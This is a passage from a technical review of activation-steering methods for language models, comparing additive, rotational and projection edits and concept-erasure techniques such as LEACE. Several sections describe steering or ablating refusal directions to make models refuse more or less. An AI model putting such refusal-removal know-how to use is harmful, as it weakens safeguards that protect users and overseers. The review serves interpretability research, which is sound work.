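All the additive methods in this study used relative-add, so the results can't show whether it works better than a fixed α. The study's argument for relative-add is geometric.

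*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes using the layer-average version for an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. An artist rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from calm to hurricane, and the researchers took the difference in means between calm and stormy passages. They tested the vectors at all 28 layers and at eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the layer's average norm. They edited only the final token at each step and generated 20 continuations per combination. A linear probe (a simple model trained on hidden states) scored how stormy each continuation was, and a judge model rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

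Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence also dropped there. Edits of the same relative size therefore had different effects at different layers. The eight combinations that Wei and colleagues chose averaged 3.5 for coherence, while Conrad's own passages scored 4.91.

They also built vectors that pointed away from broken text, such as word loops, and towards Conrad's prose. A probe trained to detect broken text scored strong edits in the middle layers as successful from every starting passage. But the language model that read the output rated it less clean as the strength increased. Choosing ρ by the probe's score alone would have led to settings that made the text worse.

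### A fixed grid at deep layers

Khan and colleagues used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, each with its own direction. For each feature, they looked for the smallest α that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They tried the same eight values of α, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer.

| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Features that never reached the threshold |
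|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | No usable result, because the text collapsed |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 |

The grid was too weak for almost half the features at layer 36 of the larger model, but strong enough to ruin the text at layer 24 of the smaller one. It reached the threshold for all 300 features at both layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B.

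Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to the state's norm of 188 there, which they say made the fixed grid apply about 2.5 times more force than at layer 22. But in their formula, h' = h + αv, the same α has a weaker effect on a longer state. Even if their code multiplied α by the norm, the edit would have been no stronger relative to the state than at layer 22, because the added vector and the state would both have been 2.5 times as long.

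So something other than the norm probably contributed to the collapse. The rising number of unresponsive features is consistent with a fixed α having less effect as norms grow, but it could also arise because fewer layers remain to process a late edit. The advice to calibrate the grid for each layer is sound under either explanation.

### How large can ρ get before the text breaks down?

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered models with the vector v that a single MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. The edit adds t times v, and Liu measures t in units of a "coherence budget":

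B = ‖h‖ / ‖v‖

The ratio t/B is ρ, the length of the added vector divided by the norm of the state. Liu measured ‖h‖ once on generic text, so this is the layer-average version of ρ.

For 24 random neurons in each of six models, Liu increased the dose until the output broke down into repetition. Liu used two more models, Mistral and Phi, as a further check. The table also shows the participation ratio, which is roughly how many entries of the hidden state carry most of its length.

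| Model | Average ρ at collapse | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 184 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models collapsed at a ρ between 1.37 and 1.79, which is good evidence for measuring strength relative to the norm. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at about a fifth of that. Liu's explanation is that a single entry accounts for almost all of Gemma's norm, so the norm greatly overstates the size of the part of the state used for most of the computation.

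A rough calculation supports this. Under the standard definition, a participation ratio of 1.1 means that the largest entry holds about 95% of the squared norm. The remaining entries together then have a length of about 0.22‖h‖. An edit of 0.31‖h‖ is about 1.4 times that length, which is close to the collapse point in the other models.

But the participation ratio doesn't predict the rest of the table well. Phi has the second-lowest ratio, yet tolerates about as much as Qwen3-4B. Gemma-3's fragility may not extend to the whole Gemma family, because Xenos and colleagues often got their best results in Gemma-2-9B at a ρ well above 0.31. However, they used a different kind of vector and scaled it to each token, so the results aren't directly comparable.

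The collapse dose also varies between neurons within a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the budget explained only 40% of that variation. A typical collapse point is therefore a place to start searching, but it isn't a safe limit for a particular vector.

The range of strengths that changes the behaviour without breaking the text depends on the behaviour. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply numbers instead of adding them. The switch began at a concept score of about 0.3 (ρ ≈ 0.31), and the output began to break down at about 0.75 (ρ ≈ 1.1). In Gemma-3-4B, a behaviour that needed a score of about 0.3 would appear only at about the point where the text collapses.

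### Is the state's norm the right unit?

Because ρ scales the edit to the state's whole norm, even ρ = 0.5 can be a very large change along d. In n dimensions, a state's component along a random direction is typically about ‖h‖/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the norm, so an edit at ρ = 0.5 adds 32 times the typical component. Directions for real behaviours aren't random, and states may have larger components along them, which would make the ratio smaller.

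*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model's judgement of hazards in images with a fear direction, rejects scaling the added vector to the length of the state. At the layers it steers, the state's average norm is between 244 and 391, while the raw difference between the class averages has a length of 33 to 59. A strength of 1 in units of the norm would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper expects it to produce broken text. It therefore measures the strength α in units of the raw difference.

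This objection applies only to starting at ρ = 1. Edits can still be measured against the norm, since one unit in *FearCaut-Qwen* is a ρ of about 0.14. *Rule vs. Consequence* used a similar range, from 0.09 to 0.14. At 0.14, 94.2% of the steered state's entries stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. The paper counts this as within the normal range, although about 99.7% of unsteered entries would fall within that distance if they followed a bell curve.

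The length of the raw difference measures how far apart states with and without the behaviour normally are. Scaling d to length 1 discards this information, and the state's norm doesn't replace it. Steering two behaviours at the same ρ turns states perpendicular to d by the same angle, but one edit might stay within the normal distance between states with and without its behaviour, while the other is several times longer than that distance.

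## What does rotating the state change, and in which plane?

Adding a vector to a state changes both its direction and its length, while rotating the state changes only its direction. Rotation doesn't need a strength tuned to the state's length, but it does require choosing a plane and an angle.

We usually describe a rotation in three dimensions by its axis, but in a space with thousands of dimensions we describe it by the plane in which it turns. The steering plane always contains d, so we only have to choose a second direction, b, to define it. The choice of b determines how much of the state can move.

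### A plane for each token, or one for all

One option is the plane that contains both h and d. Then b is the remainder r scaled to length 1, and the whole state lies in the plane, so the rotation formula becomes

h' = ‖h‖ (cos φ · d + sin φ · r/‖r‖)

The new concept score is cos φ, which can take any value from −1 to 1. With φ = 30°, token A moves from (3, 4) to (4.33, 2.5) and token B from (30, 40) to (43.3, 25). Their lengths stay at 5 and 50, and both concept scores rise from 0.6 to 0.87. Relative-add reaches the same direction at ρ ≈ 0.79, but it makes both states 1.6 times as long.

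This plane differs for each token, because h does. The alternative is to fix b in advance and use one plane for every token. Now only p, the part of h inside the plane, can turn. Its new component along d is ‖p‖ cos φ, so

c' = (‖p‖/‖h‖) cos φ

The share of the state's norm that lies in the plane, ‖p‖/‖h‖, caps the magnitude of the concept score. If the share is 0.1, the score stays between −0.1 and 0.1 at every rotation angle, so the state stays at least 84° from d. Even rotating p by 180° turns the whole state by only 11.5°.

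The states of tokens A and B have only two dimensions, so they can rotate in only one plane. To compare planes, we use a third token C, whose state (3, 4, 12) has length 13, and the direction d = (1, 0, 0). The fixed plane is spanned by the first two coordinate axes. The part of C's state in that plane has length 5, so its share of the full length is 5/13, or about 0.38.

| Edit to token C | New state | Concept score | Angle to d |
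|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | 0.23 | 76.7° |
| Fixed plane, φ = 30° | (4.33, 2.5, 12) | 0.33 | 70.5° |
| Fixed plane, φ = 0° | (5, 0, 12) | 0.38 | 67.4° |
| Own plane, φ = 30° | (11.26, 2.06, 6.17) | 0.87 | 30° |

Rotating in the state's own plane produces the intended angle, but it nearly halves the third coordinate, which may hold information unrelated to the behaviour. Rotating in the fixed plane leaves that coordinate unchanged but has a weaker effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* similarly notes that rotation in a fixed plane has difficulty reaching a required concept score.

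The share could be small in a real model. For a random plane in 3,584 dimensions, it is typically about 0.024. A plane built from the behaviour's direction should hold a larger share, but how much larger depends on the model and the token.

### Turning by an amount, or to an angle

Let θ be the current angle of p, measured from d towards b. A set-amount rotation adds the same δ to every token's angle:

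h' = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos(θ + δ) · d + sin(θ + δ) · b)

A set-angle rotation ignores θ and puts every token at the same φ. Setting φ = 30° or rotating by δ = −23.1° brings token A to the same point, at 30°. For a second state at (0, 5), the set-angle rotation also gives (4.33, 2.5), the point where A ended up. The set-amount rotation instead moves this state from 90° to 66.9°, which keeps the original 36.9° gap between the two states.

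Set-angle rotation erases any difference between tokens that the model encodes in the in-plane angle. It keeps the length of p and everything outside the plane. When the plane is the token's own, the whole state lies in it, so the rotation keeps only the norm and the direction of the remainder. Rotating back by δ undoes a set-amount rotation, but the starting angle of a set-angle rotation can't be recovered from the edited state.

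Set-amount rotation has a different weakness, because in a fixed plane no single δ strengthens the behaviour in every token. For example, δ = −23.1° turns A towards d but turns (3, −4) away from it, from −53.1° to −76.3°, which cuts that state's concept score from 0.6 to 0.24. Set-angle rotation avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use it despite the information it loses.

### Angular Steering

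Before Angular Steering, Van-Cuong Pham and Thien Huu Nguyen proposed another norm-preserving edit in 2024, Householder pseudo-rotation, which builds on mirror reflection. Reflecting a state in a hyperplane with unit normal w gives h' = h − 2(h·w)w. This flips the component along w and keeps the length, so a mirror perpendicular to d turns (−3, 4) into (3, 4). *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) describes the method as learning a hyperplane that picks out undesirable states and training a second module to predict the angle for each input. Angular Steering does not require this training.

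Vu and Nguyen construct one fixed plane and use it at every layer:

1. They compute a difference in means after each normalisation. With two normalisations per layer, a 28-layer model yields 56 candidate directions.
2. They take as d the candidate with the highest average cosine to all the others.
3. They run principal component analysis on the candidates, which finds the axis along which the candidates vary most. Removing that axis's component along d and scaling the rest to length 1 gives b.
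4. For a chosen φ, they compute cos φ · d + sin φ · b once, since it is the same for every token.
5. After each normalisation, they replace p with this vector multiplied by ‖p‖.

The last step is a set-angle rotation. The axis b captures how the behaviour's direction changes from layer to layer, so b may carry some of the behaviour too. Rotating to 90° in this plane removes the component along d, as projecting d out would, but it also moves all of the in-plane length onto b.

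An adaptive version rotates a token's state only if h·d is positive, meaning that the state already has a component towards the behaviour. This leaves many tokens unchanged, but the rule can only redirect a behaviour, not introduce it where it is missing. The cutoff is also abrupt, since a state with a component of 0.01 along d gets the full rotation and one with −0.01 gets none.

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version on refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering in 10-degree steps around the circle. All six refused more on one arc and less on the opposite arc, with the strongest effect near the middle of each. A judge model sorted the replies into four types: refusing, redirecting the user tactfully, answering after apparent reluctance, and answering directly. In five of the models, the most common type changed gradually from refusal to redirection and then to the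 two kinds of answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the trend only weakly. Steering in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models, as expected if such a plane holds only a small share of the state.

They also ran six reduced benchmarks of 100 questions each, including science questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Scores mostly stayed near the unsteered level all the way around the circle, and some rose above it, possibly by chance. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower on every benchmark across a third of the circle. Part of its drop on the mathematics test was due to formatting, because the model often found the right number but didn't present it in the expected form.

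Vu and Nguyen found that, without the adaptive rule, the models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent around the whole circle, but both 3-billion-parameter models became incoherent across a wide arc. Llama-3.2-3B mixed refusal phrases in various languages into its replies to English prompts. Qwen2.5-3B did so mainly in Chinese, and its perplexity exceeded the baseline on more than half of the circle. With the rule, perplexity was lower and steadier.

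Their explanation is that small models have less room to keep features apart, so several unrelated features share the steering plane. A related explanation is that, without the adaptive rule, the set-angle formula moves every token to the same in-plane angle, whether or not the behaviour is relevant to that token. If other features use the plane, the edit overwrites them at every token. The adaptive rule limits the edit to tokens on one side of d, so its success fits both explanations.

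### Does the formula preserve the norm?

*Selective Steering* instead claims that Angular Steering's formula changes the length of the state, and that this change makes small models collapse. If the formula did change the length, the effect could be large, because Vu and Nguyen edit the copy after normalisation and no later step would correct its length before the block uses it.

Pythagoras settles the question for the formula as printed. Write q for the part of h outside the plane, so that h = p + q and the two parts are at right angles. The formula keeps q and replaces p with ‖p‖u, where u = cos φ · d + sin φ · b. Because d and b have length 1 and are perpendicular, u also has length 1, and

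‖h'‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

Rotating token C's state to 30° gives (4.33, 2.5, 12), and its norm is still 13, since 18.75 + 6.25 + 144 = 169 = 13². The argument requires b to be perpendicular to d, which Vu and Nguyen's third step ensures. Code that skipped this step would change the norm, and low-precision arithmetic would add small rounding errors.

Appendix B.1 of *Selective Steering* tries to prove that the formula changes the state's length. It assumes that φ = 0 should leave the state unchanged, then correctly shows that, at this setting, h' = h only if p already points along d. It then infers that h' and h must have different lengths because they are different vectors. That doesn't follow, since the formula turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both have length 5.

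The starting assumption is also mistaken. φ = 0 means "turn to d" in a set-angle formula, and it means "don't turn" only in a set-amount formula. The proof actually shows that Angular Steering uses a set-angle rotation, whereas *Selective Steering* uses a set-amount one.

Still, the measured gap between the methods is large. *Selective Steering* counted how much of the output consisted of repeated 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words or tokens), averaged over all angles:

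| Model | Angular Steering, all tokens | Angular Steering, adaptive | *Selective Steering* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

If the norm isn't responsible, other differences between the methods must be. Angular Steering edits every layer, whereas *Selective Steering* edits only those where the average states with and without the behaviour have components of opposite sign along d. It therefore skips the early layers, where the two kinds of state hardly differ. It also keeps the in-plane differences between tokens that rotating to a set angle erases.

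The baselines also seem to need rechecking. The result for Gemma-2-9B, where almost all the output was repetition, conflicts with Vu and Nguyen's finding that models of this size stayed coherent. *Selective Steering* also lists identical scores for fixed-vector addition and non-adaptive Angular Steering on all four of its measures of refusal and harmfulness, in all eight models. Two different edits are unlikely to match to four decimal places in every case.

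One experiment does apply both formulas to the same selected layers, at the same angle. The set-amount formula changed behaviour strongly, while Angular Steering's set-angle formula barely changed it. *Selective Steering* presents this as proof that the norm matters, but the angle was the best one for the set-amount formula and means something different in the set-angle formula. At 90°, the set-angle formula moves token A to (0, 5), with a concept score of 0, while the set-amount formula moves it to (−4, 3), with a score of −0.8. The scores differ even though both states have length 5. A fair test would tune the angle separately for each formula, and would log the norms before and after the edit to check whether the code matches the printed equation.

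Another experiment counts against the diagnosis, because output broke down even though the norm was preserved. *Selective Steering* compared ways of choosing layers, using its own norm-preserving formula throughout. When it rotated every layer, one of its automatic harm detectors gave high scores but the other judges did not, and inspection showed that the high scores came from incoherent or repetitive text.

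### Is a fixed plane safer?

Vu and Nguyen prefer a fixed plane to each token's own. They argue that layers largely share the behaviour's direction, that a token's own plane may contain other important features, and that recomputing a plane for every token takes a lot of computation. The last reason is weak, because turning a state in its own plane takes one dot product and a few operations on vectors. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* timed a more elaborate method that begins with this same rotation and found that it slowed generation by only 0.9% to 4.0%.

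For the second reason they offer evidence. They ran the adaptive version in both kinds of plane and had the unsteered model score the text:

| Model | No steering | Fixed plane, average (highest) | Own plane, average (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
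| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The averages and peaks cover the full circle of rotation angles. In every model, the worst angle was much worse in the own plane. Benchmark scores in that plane also fell sharply, except near 90°.

However, the same φ is a far bigger edit in the state's own plane than in a fixed one. In a fixed plane that holds a tenth of the norm, no setting turns the state by more than 11.5°. In its own plane, every state becomes a multiple of d at 0°, so only its length still carries anything about the text. Between 180° and 360°, sin φ is negative and the remainder reverses, so at 270° a state with no component along d becomes its exact opposite. These settings don't give a usable edit. At 90°, a state with no component along d doesn't move, which explains why the benchmarks recovered there.

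The table therefore mixes the choice of plane with the size of the edit. For example, Gemma-2-9B's perplexity in the fixed plane hardly changed at any rotation angle, but its refusals also responded least of any model's. A small in-plane share would produce both results, although Vu and Nguyen don't report the shares. A fair comparison would match the planes on change in behaviour and then measure the damage.

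### Spherical Steering

You and colleagues use each token's own plane but avoid the extreme settings, because their method never turns a state further than d. If θ is the angle between h and d, the new state is

h' = ‖h‖ × [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ × h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) / sin θ × d]

This formula, called spherical linear interpolation or Slerp, moves the state along the shortest path on the sphere. The setting t runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which turns the state all the way to d. The final angle is (1 − t)θ, so the edit removes a fraction t of the angle. At t = 0.5, states at 90° and 60° move to 45° and 30°. They end up closer together but keep their order, and neither rotates past d. Token A moves to 26.6°, the angle it reached when α was 5, but its length stays at 5 instead of growing to 8.94.

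A gate then chooses t for each token. It compares how well the state matches d with how well it matches −d, using a formula from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Because the two directions are exact opposites, the comparison simplifies to a function of the concept score:

lean = −tanh(κc)

The lean runs from −1 for a state firmly on the side of d to 1 for a state firmly on the opposite side, and κ controls how quickly it changes. If the lean is at or below a threshold β, the gate sets t to 0. Above it,

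t = a × (lean − β) / (1 − β)

where a is the largest fraction the method may remove. You and colleagues call this a confidence gate, but it measures only alignment with d. It doesn't check how sure the model is of its answer.

The gate acts on the opposite side from Angular Steering's adaptive rule, which edits states that lean towards d. The aim here is to add truthfulness where it seems to be missing. The strength also rises gradually from zero at the threshold.

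It can change how tokens rank by concept score, though. Suppose κ = 10, β = 0 and a = 0.5. A state with c = 0.1 doesn't move. A state with c = −0.1 has a lean of 0.76, so t is 0.38 and the state turns from 95.7° to 59.3°. Its concept score rises to 0.51, far above the other state's 0.1, even though it started out pointing slightly away from truthfulness.

You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The multiple-choice columns average three scoring methods. For written answers, the score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, since a model can avoid falsehoods by telling the user nothing.

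| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, written | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 42.1 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 76.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

Spherical Steering led in every column, with the largest gains on multiple choice. The results for written answers are more mixed than the combined score shows. In Llama, the share of truthful answers didn't rise (82.3% before, 82.1% after), and the combined score improved only because the answers were more informative. In Qwen, truthfulness rose from 83.7% to 88.0%, while informativeness fell by half a point.

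You et al. attribute Spherical Steering's gains to preserving the norm, and the weaker written answers of additive methods to changing it. But in Llama, contrastive activation addition slightly improved the written score, as did a baseline that scales the outputs of attention heads. Spherical Steering also differs from plain addition both in rotating the state and in deciding token by token whether to act. Ordinary addition with a similar gate might have captured some of the gain, and only a test that varies nothing but the norm could separate the norm's effect from the gate's.

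### Leaving the plane to protect other features

For a given norm and concept score, rotating in the plane spanned by h and d gives the point closest to h. That is the best choice if every other direction matters equally, but it may not be if some features overlap with d, because raising the concept score then raises those features too.

COAST, the method that *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* proposes, picks the point that disturbs other features least. With c* as the desired concept score, it solves

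minimise (h' − h)ᵀ Σ (h' − h), subject to ‖h'‖ = ‖h‖ and h'·d = c*‖h‖

The matrix Σ determines how heavily a change to the state is penalised in each direction. Ideally, it would be the average of ffᵀ over all the features f worth protecting. The penalty to minimise would then be the average squared change in the state's dot product with those features.

Let d = (1, 0, 0) be the formality direction and f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) the politeness direction, which overlaps with it. The state h is (0, 0, 1), and the target formality score is 0.6. Rotating h in the plane of h and d gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which raises the alignment with politeness from 0 to 0.36. The point (0.6, −0.45, 0.66) has the same length and formality score, but its alignment with politeness is still 0 because its second coordinate, which lies outside that plane, cancels the overlap. Reaching this point changes the third coordinate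 more, from 1 to 0.66 instead of 0.8. If politeness were the only feature in Σ, COAST would target this point, but with many features it has to compromise between them.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST uses the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text instead. This penalizes changes along directions where states usually have large components, and it accounts for features that tend to appear together. But the average is taken without subtracting the mean state, so COAST also protects the large offset that all states share. That offset could dominate the penalty if it is much larger than the variation around it.

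The answer has no simple formula in general, so COAST starts from the own-plane rotation and improves it by gradient descent, keeping the norm and concept score fixed at every step. When changes in all directions are penalized equally, that rotation is already optimal and COAST reduces to Slerp.

In practice the two performed almost identically. Averaged over a range of steering strengths:

| Model | Perplexity, Slerp | Perplexity, COAST | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp | Benchmark accuracy, COAST |
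|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.60 | 6.53 | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.67 | 5.56 | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.81 | 2.80 | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.15 | 2.15 | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The largest difference in average accuracy is a third of a percentage point, on benchmarks with 100 questions each. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* suggests that gradient descent with large steps sometimes missed the optimum, which could explain why COAST scored below Slerp in some cases, but not why its gains in others were so small. Perhaps the own-plane rotation already disturbs correlated features very little, or perhaps Σ doesn't identify the features that the benchmarks depend on.

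The evidence for Σ is a correlation below −0.9 between the predicted disturbance and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. But the data points come from addition and COAST at different strengths. A stronger edit increases almost any measure of disturbance and also lowers accuracy, so even a poor choice of Σ might have produced a similar correlation.

The number of tokens edited may matter more than exactly where the edit moves the state. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied COAST and ordinary addition to a short run of tokens starting at the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, editing one or a few tokens often kept much of the effect on behaviour and harmed general ability less than editing every token.

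## What does projecting a direction out remove, and what remains?

Projecting out deletes a state's component along d and keeps the remainder:

h' = h − (h·d)d = r

Projecting out a direction has no strength setting, because the size of the edit depends on the state. Token A loses 3 units along d and becomes (0, 4), while token B loses 30 and becomes (0, 40). Getting the same results by subtracting a fixed vector would require a different α for each token.

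Afterwards the concept score is 0. The remainder has length √(1 − c²)‖h‖, so the norm shrinks by the factor √(1 − c²), and the state turns by the angle whose sine is |c|:

| Concept score before | Share of the norm that remains | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 5.7° |
| 0.3 | 95.4% | 17.5° |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 36.9° |
| 0.9 | 43.6% | 64.2° |

A state at right angles to d doesn't change. Repeating the edit has no further effect, because no component along d is left to remove.

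Projecting out d makes states that differ only along d identical. The states (3, 4), (10, 4) and (−3, 4) all become (0, 4), so later layers can't recover from the edited state how strongly each one showed the behaviour. Projection also removes negative components, such as the −3 in (−3, 4). If d runs from bluntness to flattery, projecting it out removes both, unless the code edits only states with a positive component.

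Removing a random direction is a useful control. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of a state's squared norm, so removing it turns the state by only about 0.9°. If a behaviour changes when researchers remove d but not when they remove a random direction, losing one dimension isn't enough to explain the change. But removing a random direction is a much smaller edit. At c = 0.6, projecting out d removes 36% of the squared norm, nearly 1,500 times as much. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction along which the states have an equally large component.

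### Does zero mean "absent"?

In the earlier honesty example, where d was (1, 0), projecting out d sets the first coordinate of every state to 0. That isn't a neutral value, because even the dishonest states average 2 on that coordinate.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that this problem is common. Typical states often lie far from the origin, and most behaviours are usually present to some degree. The offset that all states share adds to the problem, because a direction computed as a difference in means may not be perpendicular to that offset. If ordinary text has an average component μ along d, projecting out d shifts the average ordinary token's state by μ, even where the behaviour is irrelevant.

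The offset may also be useful to the model. In the 2023 post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen guesses that it exists to preserve information about a feature's intensity. Normalisation discards length, so a state made up of one feature alone couldn't express that intensity. With a shared offset added, weak and strong versions of the feature point in different directions. If the guess is right, deleting part of the offset could also change how later layers read the intensity of other features.

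The corrected edit sets the component to μ instead of 0:

h' = h − (h·d − μ)d

Suppose ordinary tokens have components along d between 18 and 22, with an average of 20. Projecting out d moves each token by 18 to 22 units, while the corrected edit, which sets every component to 20, moves each by at most 2. Both edits remove all differences between tokens along d.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* estimates μ from examples without the behaviour. Its full method, affine concept editing, then adds a multiple of the raw difference in means. A multiplier of 0 puts the component at its average for examples without the behaviour, and a multiplier of 1 puts it at its average for examples with it. In tests on ten models, the method controlled refusal more consistently across prompts than plain addition did.

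The best evidence for the correction comes from an RWKV v5 model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain projection made it produce strings of meaningless characters, while the corrected edit gave coherent text. Plain projection was less drastic in Llama 2, so the correction may matter much more in some models than in others. But it isn't a complete remedy. In tests on eight models, *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that plain removal can disturb ordinary answers when d overlaps the average state, and that the mean correction can disturb them too.

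### What can a linear reader no longer recover?

Research on concept erasure studies when an edit makes information unreadable, usually to a linear reader, which predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the state's entries. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear reader can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, exactly when the average states with and without the concept are equal.

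Projecting out the difference in means meets this condition in one step. The difference m₊ − m₋ lies entirely along d, so removing d makes the two means equal. In the honesty example, both means become (0, 5).

A direction from a trained classifier carries no such guarantee. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats. The LEACE paper tested INLP on BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional states, to remove information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on). After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE, the method the paper introduces, removed 17 dimensions.

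That method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula comes down to

h' = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − m) / (d·Σ⁻¹d)] d

Here m is the average state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the state vary together. The edit moves the state only along d, as projecting out does. But it sets the component along d to the value that the rest of the state would predict. Suppose the average state is (2, 5), and the first coordinate usually rises by 0.5 when the second rises by 1. With d = (1, 0), the state (9, 7) changes as follows:

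| Edit | New state |
|---|---|
| Project out | (0, 7) |
| Mean-corrected, μ = 2 | (2, 7) |
| LEACE | (3, 7) |

All three edits hide the concept from a linear reader. LEACE also keeps the usual relationship between the two coordinates, so its result looks more like a normal state. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out is the least disruptive eraser if the states average zero and have the same variance in every direction. Real states don't average zero, so in theory LEACE should disrupt them less. In preliminary tests, however, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that LEACE didn't make steering more consistent and often made it worse.

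Information can also remain when the averages are equal. Suppose the second coordinate is 4 or 6 equally often in honest states and always 5 in dishonest ones. The averages match, but an MLP could identify honesty from the distance to 5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erasure with non-linear classifiers. It points out too that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance, because the guarantee covers only the average loss.

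The LEACE paper reports an experiment on gender bias that shows how the information can return. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested how well a classifier identified each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

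A new linear classifier recovered much of the bias, even though linear classifiers could no longer predict gender overall. One likely reason is that the averages for women and men matched across all biographies but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats matching overall and matching within each profession as separate requirements, and a method can meet the first but fail the second.

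### Does the model use the information?

A classifier may detect information that the model never uses, and removing that information would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for this by erasing a property and measuring whether the model's predictions get worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds two checks. Performance should drop more than it does when the same amount of random information is removed, and putting the property back should restore most of the performance.

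In BERT, removing a property does the most harm at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. Linear classifiers predict part of speech best from the earlier layers, but erasing it with LEACE, one layer at a time, had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6, but INLP removed so many dimensions that the effect may have had little to do with part of speech.

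The LEACE researchers then erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. An edit at one layer changes the states at later layers, so they fitted each eraser on states that the previous ones had already edited. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier linear eraser that ignores correlations between features, and with removing random directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column shows the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

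| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost nothing, so the models probably rely on part of speech. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. SAL hides the same linear information as LEACE but did far more harm, which suggests that it damaged other features. LEACE probably damaged some too, because both Pythia models in the table ended up worse than a model that ignores context, and losing part of speech shouldn't by itself do that much harm.

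### How can a behaviour survive?

A concept may occupy several directions, and removing one leaves the others in place. Later layers can also write d back. For example, if we remove d from the stream after layer 10, an MLP at layer 15 can still recompute the same information from what remains and add it again.

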